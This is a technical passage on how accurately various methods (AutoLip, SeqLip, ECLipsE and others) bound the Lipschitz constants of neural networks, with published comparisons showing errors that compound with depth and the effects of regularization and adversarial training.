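Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs, 3 to 9 hidden layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer on 15,000 points from a smooth random function. They report 4 to 10 layers because they count the output layer. They computed lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants using gradients at data points, simulated annealing (a random search that gradually narrows) and a grid.

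| Hidden layers | Data points | Annealing | Grid search | SeqLip | AutoLip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.36 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 4 | 6.77 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 5.27 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 |
| 9 | 10.04 | 5.77 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

With nine hidden layers, SeqLip is 144 times the grid value and AutoLip is 1,126 times. The grid value is a lower bound because a grid can miss a tiny steep region, so these factors may be somewhat too large. Annealing did worse than checking the data points on three of the four networks. The gradient norm is constant within each linear region, so a local search gets no information about which way to move.

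AutoLip overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 per hidden layer on all four networks. A factor of 2 per layer compounds to 1,024 over ten layers. The cause can be seen by repeatedly applying the network R(x) + R(−x), which computes |x|, to its own output. The result is still |x|, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but with k hidden layers the product of the spectral norms is 2ᵏ. The weight matrix before each ReLU outputs a multiple of (1, −1), and the ReLU sets one of the two values to zero. The next matrix amplifies multiples of (1, 1) the most, but the ReLU never outputs a nonzero multiple of that vector. This is a simple case of misaligned singular vectors. SeqLip accounts for the ReLU states between each pair of matrices and returns exactly 1 for every k.

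On the trained networks, SeqLip improves on AutoLip by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.26 per hidden layer. Scaman and Virmaux's idealized estimate is a factor of π, but trained networks don't meet its assumptions.

The error that remains in SeqLip has two sources. It chooses the on/off states of each layer separately, so the worst cases of neighbouring factors can require signals that don't occur together. It also allows states that no input produces. Like LipSDP and the product, it uses only the weights, so its bound has to hold for the worst possible biases. On the staircase network from the section on norms, ignoring the biases is enough to make the bound at least n/2 times too large for n neurons. In the trained network with 16 hidden neurons that Wang and colleagues checked, the relaxed constant agreed with the true one, so allowing these states added no error. Scaman and Virmaux don't report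 relaxed constants for their deeper networks, so we can't separate the two sources there.

Interval methods also lose accuracy as networks get deeper. According to Bhowmick and colleagues, these methods ignore how neurons depend on each other, and the resulting overestimates accumulate across the layers.

Using too large a constant for the activation function also causes an error that multiplies with each layer. Scaman and Virmaux use 1 as the constant for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, while Luo and colleagues show that the right value is 1/4. For a network with nine hidden sigmoid layers, using 1 makes the product larger than necessary by a factor of 4⁹, or about 262,000, apart from any other error.

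There are no exact values for deeper networks, but a smaller upper bound can still show that a larger one is loose. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) compares the product with ECLipsE, a fast method that breaks LipSDP's program into small pieces, on networks trained to predict California house prices. For 3 layers of 50 neurons, the product is 134 and ECLipsE gives 4.10. For 20 layers of 200 neurons, the product is 10¹⁸ and ECLipsE gives 0.058. The true constant is at most ECLipsE's value, so the product is too large by a factor of at least 10¹⁹. These deepest networks underfit the data and are nearly constant functions, but the product depends only on the sizes of the weights, so it doesn't reflect this.

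### Training and regularization

Jordan and Dimakis trained a network with two inputs and 80 hidden neurons for 1,000 epochs on 256 synthetic points, and computed its exact Lipschitz constant over the unit square every 25 epochs. Both the exact constant and the estimators' absolute errors grew during training. When they widened the layers of a similar network, the exact constant increased only slightly, but the gap between it and the fast estimates kept growing. Changes in the estimates over training or width therefore reflect both changes in the network and changes in the estimator's error.

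Part of the rise during training probably comes from the loss function. These are classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Once a network classifies the data correctly, scaling up its scores lowers the loss further and also raises the constant. In their early-stopping experiment, Jordan and Dimakis found average exact constants of 1.0 for random networks and 446 for trained ones. The shapes of the networks differ, but that hardly explains a factor of over 400.

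In Jordan and Dimakis's experiment, the Lipschitz constants grew roughly exponentially with the number of 20-neuron hidden layers. In Scaman and Virmaux's, the grid value stayed near 7 from three to six hidden layers and reached 17 at nine. Scaman and Virmaux's networks fit a smooth function whose steepness doesn't depend on the network, so there was less reason to expect extra layers to make the fitted function steeper.

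Jordan and Dimakis tested regularizers using the same 80-neuron architecture, data and training length. They chose the strength of each weight penalty so that it didn't affect accuracy, then tracked the exact Lipschitz constant.

- The constant rose during training under every scheme.
- A penalty on the squared sizes of the weights (l2 regularization) led to a higher constant than no regularization at all, which Jordan and Dimakis found surprising.
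- Adversarial training was the most effective way to keep the constant down. It replaced every training point with a version in which each coordinate moves by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss.

The success of adversarial training makes sense for the l-infinity constant, because it trains on l-infinity perturbations chosen to change the output as much as possible. The result for l2 regularization shows why the exact value matters. The penalty shrinks the weights, which usually shrinks the product of the layer norms, so judging by that product, the penalty might well have seemed to help. But the experiment covers one dataset and one architecture, and Jordan and Dimakis report no repeated runs. This is enough to refute the idea that weight penalties always lower the Lipschitz constant, but not to establish that they usually raise it.

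### From small networks to large ones

LipSDP-Network can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant, CLEVER can err in either direction, and the product of the layer norms can be too large by a factor of about 2 per layer. These faults carry over from small networks to large ones.

No correction factor learned on small networks would be safe to apply to an image classifier, because the size of the error varies too much even among small networks. The product was 27 percent too high on a network with 32 hidden neurons and 237 percent too high on one with 24. FastLip's error changed by a factor of six between two settings in the same paper.

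The sample of networks is also biased. Branch and bound finishes quickly when the initial bounds are good enough to discard most regions, so the networks with known exact constants tend to be those on which the bounds work well. Networks on which the search doesn't finish, like Splittgerber's larger ReLU network for the wine data, have no measured error, so the typical error among all networks of similar size is probably larger than the tables show.

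For a large network, we can still measure how uncertain the constant is by computing both a lower and an upper bound, as Wang and colleagues did for their network with 256 hidden neurons. Scaman and Virmaux did the same for convolutional networks trained on MNIST. With three ReLU layers, annealing gives a lower bound of 25.5 and SeqLip gives an upper estimate of 86. With nine, the values are 107.8 and 820,000, so the constant is uncertain by a factor of about 7,600. For AlexNet they report only upper estimates, 36.2 million from AutoLip and 5.45 million from SeqLip.
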